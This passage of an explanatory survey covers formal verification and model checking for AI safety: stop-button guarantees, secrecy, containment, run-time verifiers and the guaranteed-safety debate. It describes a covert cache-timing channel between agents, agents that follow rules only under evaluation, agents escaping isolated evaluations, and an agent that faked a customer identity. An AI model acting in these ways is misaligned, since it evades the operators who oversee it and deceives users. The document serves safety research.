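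It is also possible to verify the program directly, without a separate model. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs still depend on stating the right property, but they don't depend on a language model's translation of the program.

It is also unclear how much the formal languages contributed to Cherny's result, because the accounts include no comparison with Opus 5.5 reading the code without them. Anthropic later compared four methods on 21 known bugs in other software. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 found 11 by reviewing the source code and eight by writing informal correctness proofs. When the researchers told it which rule the code was supposed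 to obey, it found 20 and 21, respectively. This suggests that knowing the right rule matters more than the choice between these two methods. However, none of the four methods was model checking, and the bugs came from databases and compression or image libraries, so the test does not settle how much formal languages help find race conditions in an agent's framework.

### Permissions without an order of steps

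A simpler check is possible if the requirement concerns single actions. NVIDIA's OpenShell runs agents in a sandbox, where a supervisor compares each outbound request with a written policy. The policy can, for example, permit an agent to read from a service but not write to it. NVIDIA's Policy Prover examines the policy before the agent starts.

A policy can permit more than its author intended, for instance through a wildcard in a list of ports. The documentation page *Policy Prover* explains that the tool turns the policy into constraints for Z3, an SMT solver, and asks whether any concrete values satisfy a dangerous property. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) presents a similar check for rules in its expression language CEL. Suppose a rule permits ports 80 and 443, but only in production:

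(production ∧ port = 80) ∨ (production ∧ port = 443).

An agent asked to tidy this up might write

(production ∧ port = 80) ∨ port = 443.

A solver that looks for a difference between the two finds port 443 outside production, which only the second rule permits.

The policy is fixed and the question concerns one request, so there are no transitions to explore. The result therefore does not depend on what the language model does or how the workflow changes. If the policy permits no upload to a certain website and the supervisor enforces the policy, no sequence of steps contains such an upload. This holds even if the agent has a shell, provided that the shell's traffic also passes through the supervisor.

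But a fixed permission cannot depend on what happened before. Suppose an agent needs to read customer records and post to a public website. The solver can verify that the policy permits both, but not that the agent posts only after a person has approved the text, because the policy has no state in which to record the approval. Verifying that requirement takes a model with steps, such as Agentproof's graph, and assurance that the agent has no other way to reach the website.

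## Which AI safety properties the cases establish

The seven cases range from part of a spacecraft's software to the workflows of language-model agents. The table lists one representative check from each case.

| Case | Modelled part | Builder of the model | Tool | Property | Result | Assumption about the real system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Agent | task management in the executive | people, from Lisp code | SPIN | tasks stop if a condition they rely on breaks | three violations, also present in the code | the simplified model behaves like the code |
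| Agent programs with beliefs and goals | a car's decision program and its inputs | AJPF, by running the program; people list the inputs | AJPF | the car accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe | holds | the belief is true |
| Vehicle platoons | vehicles, messages and durations | people | UPPAAL | a completed join takes 50 to 90 seconds | holds | durations are right and messages arrive at once |
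| Leukaemia classifier | the whole network and noise on its inputs | FANNet, from the weights | nuXmv | noise does not change the label | holds up to ±11% for 32 samples | real noise takes the modelled form |
| Language models as policies | a game and one choice per state | people (game), queries to the language model (choices) | Storm | probability of a bad outcome | between 0 and 1, depending on the language model | choices depend only on the current state |
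| Plans in plain language | a plan and its situation | GPT-5 | NuSMV | the plan reaches its goal | correct verdict on 95.9% of resolved plans | the translation is faithful |
| Agent workflows | steps and permitted transitions | Agentproof, from framework code | Agentproof | every step can reach an exit | two dead ends in 18 test workflows | the graph includes everything the agent can do |

Each result is a fact about the model. None of the checkers tested the assumptions in the last column. Testing those requires other evidence, such as tests of the car's sensors or measurements of how long a lane change takes.

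Counterexamples depend much less on these assumptions. The checks of the Remote Agent, the satellite programs and the Claude Agent SDK were useful mostly for the faults that their counterexamples exposed.

The cases differ most in where the model came from, which largely determines what kind of mistake to expect. People who build a model by hand leave things out, and their model goes out of date when the program changes. A tool that extracts the model from code can be rerun after every change, but it misses whatever it does not read, such as the data that passes through a workflow. Models learned from recordings, as in AgentGuard and ProbGuard, lack events that have not happened yet. When a language model writes the model, the result may be plausible but describe a different system.

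The cases also differ in how they handle the neural network. Only FANNet modelled the network's calculation. Gross and colleagues queried the language model in each state, the shields restricted a network's actions from outside, and Agentproof assumed that the language model could make any choice. Of these approaches, only Agentproof's needs neither a new check nor a run-time shield for its result to hold after the language model is updated. Because it allows every choice, it also raises false alarms about choices that no language model would make.

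### Six kinds of property

The properties in the cases fall into six kinds, which differ in what a checker needs to decide them:

| Property | Example | What the checker needs | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | G ¬misclassified | the reachable states | leukaemia classifier |
| Order of actions | ¬deploy W approve | a monitor that runs alongside the model | agent workflows |
| Deadlock | some reachable state has no way forward | the outgoing transitions of each state | Remote Agent |
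| Progress under fairness | fair → F inspected | a search for cycles, and a list of assumptions | inspection drone |
| Deadline | G(joined → 50 ≤ x ≤ 90) | clocks, and limits on every duration | vehicle platoons |
| Probability bound | P≤0.01(F crash) | a probability for every outcome | learned policies |

Checking the top four properties requires only states and transitions, while deadlines and probability bounds also require numbers. The modeller can replace an unknown number with a range, but the result then holds only if the true value is in that range.

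Many practical requirements on agents, such as "no e-mail without approval" and "no deletion without a backup", belong to the upper four kinds. These requirements concern what an agent does and when, which the program around a language model can record.

### What an operator can force

None of the logics in the cases properly expresses a guarantee that an operator can stop an agent, because they do not distinguish the operator's choices from the agent's.

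A stop button could have either of two designs. In both, the operator presses the button or waits at every step, and the agent complies or continues. In one design, pressing the button ends the agent's process whatever the agent does. In the other, it sends the agent a request, and the agent stops only if it complies.

| Formula | Meaning | Button ends the process | Button sends a request |
|---|---|---|---|
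| AF stopped | the agent stops on every run | false | false |
| AG EF stopped | a stop always remains possible | true | true |
| AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩ F stopped | the operator can always force a stop | true | false |

The first formula is too strong, since an operator may be content to let the agent work. The second is too weak because it is true even if stopping the agent requires the agent's cooperation. Only the third distinguishes the two designs. It belongs to alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which extends CTL with the quantifier ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩, meaning that the operator has a strategy that works whatever the other players do.

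To evaluate the third formula, the checker starts with the stopped states. It then adds any state in which the operator has an action that leads into that set no matter what the agent does. Pressing the button is such an action if it ends the process. If the button only sends a request, the agent can continue, so the checker adds no states.

The shields in the UPPAAL case came from a similar calculation. It determines whether the strategic property ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩ G safe holds, meaning that the controller can keep the system safe whatever its physical surroundings do. But none of the seven cases included a check of what a person can force on an agent.

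MCMAS, a model checker for multi-agent systems, supports ATL. The modeller describes each agent separately, listing its states, actions and the conditions under which each action is available. MCMAS then uses binary decision diagrams to search the joint states.

Here, unlike before, a pass carries over to the real system only if the model gives the operator no extra options. If the model includes a power switch that the operator cannot reach in practice, the proof may depend on using that switch. The model may give the agent more options than it really has, because an operator who can win against all of them can also win against fewer.

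The operator also has to know which action to take. Suppose an agent runs on one of two servers, and the operator can switch off either. Switching off the wrong one warns the agent, which then locks the controls. Each state has a correct action, so the formula is true, but an operator who cannot see where the agent is running has to guess. The checker must therefore consider only strategies that choose the same action in states that look the same to the operator. This makes the problem much harder, and no algorithm can solve it in general for teams whose members see different things and remember the past.

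### Secrecy and pairs of runs

Secrecy is another property that the cases do not cover. Suppose a program knows a secret bit and prints one bit that an outsider can see. Each run can be written as a pair with the secret bit first:

- A harmless program prints either bit, whatever the secret is. Its runs are (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1).
- A leaking program prints the secret. Its runs are (0,0) and (1,1).

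Both runs of the leaking program are also runs of the harmless one, so any LTL formula that holds on all runs of the harmless program also holds on all runs of the leaking program. No LTL formula can therefore hold for the harmless program and fail for the leaking one, because secrecy depends on which runs exist together.

HyperLTL solves this by adding variables that stand for whole runs. One formula for secrecy is

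∀π ∀π′ ∃π″. G(secret(π″) = secret(π) ∧ visible(π″) = visible(π′)).

For any two runs π and π′, there must be a third with the secret of π and the visible behaviour of π′. An outsider who sees that behaviour then cannot rule out any secret. The leaking program fails because it has the runs (0,0) and (1,1) but not (0,1).

The formula does not account for probabilities. A program that prints the secret bit 99 per cent of the time and the opposite bit otherwise can produce all four combinations of secret and output, so it passes, even though the outsider can guess the secret almost every time.

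Over-approximation makes a pass trustworthy for ordinary safety properties, but here the extra runs it adds can hide a leak. If the finite model allows the language model to write anything, it has all four runs and satisfies the formula, even if the real language model copies every password it reads.

A better design keeps the secret away from the language model, for example by having a tool store the password and give the language model only a label for it. One can then treat the language model's choices as a public input and require that any two runs with the same public inputs look the same from outside. This version uses only universal quantifiers over runs, so if it holds on an over-approximation, it also holds on the system being approximated.

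Checking it requires running two copies of the model side by side, which squares the number of states. The 282 million states of the ten e-mail agents would become 8 × 10^16. The formula with ∃ is even harder to check, because the checker has to find a suitable third run for every pair.

Robustness around every possible input is also a property of pairs of runs. FANNet could use an ordinary formula only because it fixed one patient's data and compared the outputs for noisy versions of that data with a known label.

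### Honesty, harm and intentions

For other safety properties, the problem is how to label the model's states. A checker can evaluate G ¬harmful only if the model specifies which states are harmful.

Honesty is easiest to define for programs that store their beliefs explicitly. With the operators from the car example, one could require

G(A say(p) → B p),

AJPF could check the property "the agent says p only if it believes p" by looking up p in the agent's list of beliefs. A language model has no such list, and researchers have no agreed way to read its beliefs from its internal activity.

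Harmful content is difficult to define even when the text is fully visible. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of an authentic photograph shown out of context, which may mislead people depending on who sees it and where. Developers can use a classifier to decide what counts as harmful, but the result is then only as reliable as the classifier, as with AgentVerify's rule against deceptive answers.

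Intentions are hard to verify for a different reason. If one agent always follows the rules and another follows them only under evaluation, both have the same runs in a model of the evaluation, so no formula can distinguish them. A larger model could include the situations where they differ, but the modeller would need to know those situations and how the second agent behaves in them.

Model checking cannot verify a system's behaviour in an environment that nobody has modelled. A requirement such as "the agent never damages a customer's database" may be clear, but checking it requires a model of the database and everything else the agent can affect.

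### Containment and the list of channels

Containment seems better suited to model checking, because whether a message passes between two agents is a definite fact. Suppose agents 1 and 2 must not communicate, and the model lists the channels: direct messages, a shared folder and a log that both can read. The checker can search for any chain of steps by which something agent 1 writes reaches agent 2. This may reveal an indirect route, such as an error message that copies a file name into the log.

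If the checker finds no route, the agents cannot communicate through the listed channels. But suppose both agents can download software packages through a shared cache that the model omits. Agent 1 can send one bit by either requesting a package or not. Agent 2 then requests the same package and times the download, which is fast if the package was already in the cache. Repeating this with other packages can transmit a whole message. The proof is still correct because it covers only the listed channels.

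In 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which agents reached outside systems from evaluations that were meant to be isolated.

Engineers can shorten the list of channels by separating the machines and routing all traffic through one supervisor. Testers can look for channels missing from the list, and finding even one shows that the list is incomplete. Searching the model cannot prove that the list is complete, because the model contains only the listed channels.

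### Evidence from 38 studies

Dantas and colleagues assessed how strong the evidence is for language-model agents in general. They searched six databases in May 2026 and found 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour. They report that existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions, while repairing a real software project can take hundreds.

The main explanation given for this limit on plan length is state explosion, but length alone does not cause it, since a fixed plan whose actions always succeed has only one run. The number of states explodes when actions can fail and later steps depend on exactly which ones did. With 500 such actions, the model has to distinguish up to 2^500, or about 10^150, combinations. If only the number of failures matters, it has to track a count with at most 501 possible values. Longer plans can therefore be checked if a small part of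 the history is enough to decide the property.

The survey also rates nine main claims with GRADE, a system from medicine for judging how certain evidence is. Seven receive the lowest rating, "very low", meaning the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. One of the seven, that static checks find structural defects in under a second, rests on Agentproof's 18 workflows. The two claims rated "moderate" are that no agent scored above 60 per cent on a large safety benchmark and that language models usually write temporal formulas with correct syntax. Neither shows that verification makes agents safer.

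These ratings are, if anything, generous, because Dantas and colleagues start each claim at "high" and then mark it down, whereas observational studies start at "low" under GRADE's own guidelines.

The survey is also incomplete. When three of its authors repeated the search in September, they found only 13 of the 38 studies again, along with 11 others that met the criteria. Ten of those 11 had already been available in May, so the original search missed at least ten studies, which weakens any claim that no study has done something. The general conclusion probably still holds, because most of the claims rest on one or two studies in narrow domains.

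### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports that blocking 94 per cent of unsafe actions at run time still left fewer than 5 per cent of tasks completed safely in most settings. This result comes from a single study, in which a language model with the rules in its prompt, not a model checker, blocked the actions.

The agents handled simulated customer requests for an airline and a shop. They used two fairly small language models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. Before changing a booking or an order, an agent had to verify the customer's identity and obtain confirmation, and it was not allowed to invent data. A task counted as safe only if the agent broke none of these rules. The verifier could reject an action up to three times, after which the agent's last proposal went through. The table compares agents without a verifier and agents whose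 verifier knew the rules:

| Language model and domain | No verifier: completed | No verifier: completed safely | Verifier: completed | Verifier: completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

In this experiment, the rate of safe completion stayed the same or rose slightly, although the survey summarises the claim as "enforcement reduces" that rate. The rate was low from the start, partly because the agents failed most of the tasks anyway. Sah and colleagues themselves use "verifier tax" to mean the additional computation. Runs with a verifier used between 2.0 and 2.8 times as many tokens as runs without one.

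The 94 per cent is the share of forbidden proposals that the verifier intercepted, and it applies only to GPT-OSS-20B in the shop. It is hard to reconcile with the other results. This agent completed 21.2 per cent of tasks unsafely without the verifier and 20.9 per cent with it. The automatic audit found invented data in 93.7 per cent of the agent's shop episodes. The verifier and the audit may therefore have counted different things as violations.

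Dantas and colleagues attribute the low rate of safe completion to blocked agents looking for another unsafe route. The clearest example in Sah and colleagues does not support this. A customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got access to an account. This agent had no verifier, so nothing had blocked it. Rejections alone also seem to have reduced task completion only slightly. Agents completed 18.7 per cent of the tasks with a verifier rejection but no other error, compared with 21.3 per cent of those with neither.

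Sah and colleagues propose a stricter test in ordinary code: an agent may use an identifier only if it has appeared earlier in the session. For an identifier i, this is the order property

¬use(i) W seen(i).

A monitor can enforce this property by comparing text, without using a language model. Such a monitor would have stopped the John Doe lookup, but it would not have helped the agent complete the task properly.

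Results from a different design suggest that blocking need not reduce performance. Dantas and colleagues report that a system called Agent-C replaces a forbidden tool call with a permitted one while the language model is still writing the call. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 per cent, and the task score rose from 66.1 to 70.6 per cent. The better result may be partly due to the stronger language model.

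### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some researchers hope for proofs about much larger systems than these. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a general framework with a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof that the AI system satisfies the specification in that model. This has the same form as M ⊨ φ, but M now has to describe the relevant part of the world.

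Dickson argues that such proofs will not protect against major AI threats in the near term. He gives five reasons:

- **Proofs concern symbols.** Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore reduce the failure rate only to about 40 per cent.
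- **The world is too complex to model.** To predict whether a new virus is harmful, one would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single minimal cell for 20 minutes.
- **The starting data are missing.** Mapping a millionth of a human brain took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.
- **AI will help too late.** It can already help with proofs, but the harder work is modelling and specification.
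- **A proof may describe a different machine.** A customer cannot tell whether the device on the table, or the chatbot at the other end of the line, is the one in the proof.

Defenders reply that they would design systems so that proofs are possible, rather than try to verify arbitrary ones. They would also have infrastructure refuse any request an AI system sends without a proof. A proof does not require a complete simulation. For example, the energy of an ideal spring stays constant, so one can bound its movement for all time without calculating any steps.

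One commenter also objects that Dickson attacks a broader claim than the one in the proposals. The proposals are for DNA synthesisers that cannot produce *certain* pathogens. Given a list of forbidden sequences, this becomes a forbidden-state property that can be checked without simulating a body. But the property then depends on the list, which would not include a new pathogen. Containment depends on the list of channels in the same way.

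Dickson also overstates the advocates' demand when he says they want failure rates of zero. By his own account, Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the risk from a synthesised sequence stay below a specified bound. The cases with learned policies show that such bounds are possible if the probabilities are correct.

His objection is strongest where harm occurs outside the verified system. For example, a program might send only ordinary queries to a database on someone else's server, and one of them might trigger an unknown fault. A proof that rules this out would need a model of that server, including the fault. A spring has a conserved quantity that makes it easy to bound its future behavior, but nobody knows of anything comparable for the internet or for human societies.

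Distinguishing computer systems from their effects on the world resolves part of the disagreement. Programs have precise rules, so a faithful model is at least possible. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, with a proof that the code does exactly what its specification requires. The proof took years of expert work, which AI may greatly reduce. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI systems given only a specification produced verified programs in 27 per cent of cases with Lean, 44 per cent with Rust and 82 per cent with Dafny. His group was also working on verifying the messaging app Signal.

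In another talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said that AGI without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, like medicines without such bounds. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* likewise favours using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks that relying on such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive.

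The largest practical attempt has also changed course. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme under Dalrymple to show that AI can work in critical domains with mathematical guarantees. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the agency cancelled a planned strand on specialised AI because general-purpose systems had improved faster than Dalrymple expected, and he thought they would soon acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. He proposed a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration.

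In 2026, Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* announces that the programme has also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and will concentrate on cybersecurity. Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, moves £18 million from machine learning to verification tools. The programme originally planned to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper", but she now considers timely international agreement on this less likely.

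The new focus is close to what Dickson recommended, but ARIA's stated reasons are the speed of AI progress and the political outlook, not a finding that the larger proofs are impossible. ARIA still hopes to extend the programme's methods to energy, transport and medical devices.

Dalrymple, once "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", explains his turn towards moral realism as a basis for aligned AI in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. Others continue to research formal verification. *GSAI Seminar May 2026* (Lummis, 2026) announced a talk in which Gagandeep Singh of the University of Illinois would dispute the view that formal verification cannot scale to frontier AI.

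ARIA's research plan now includes some of Dickson's objections. Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to examine carefully. She also lists as an open problem how the recipient of a proof can know that it describes the system in front of them.
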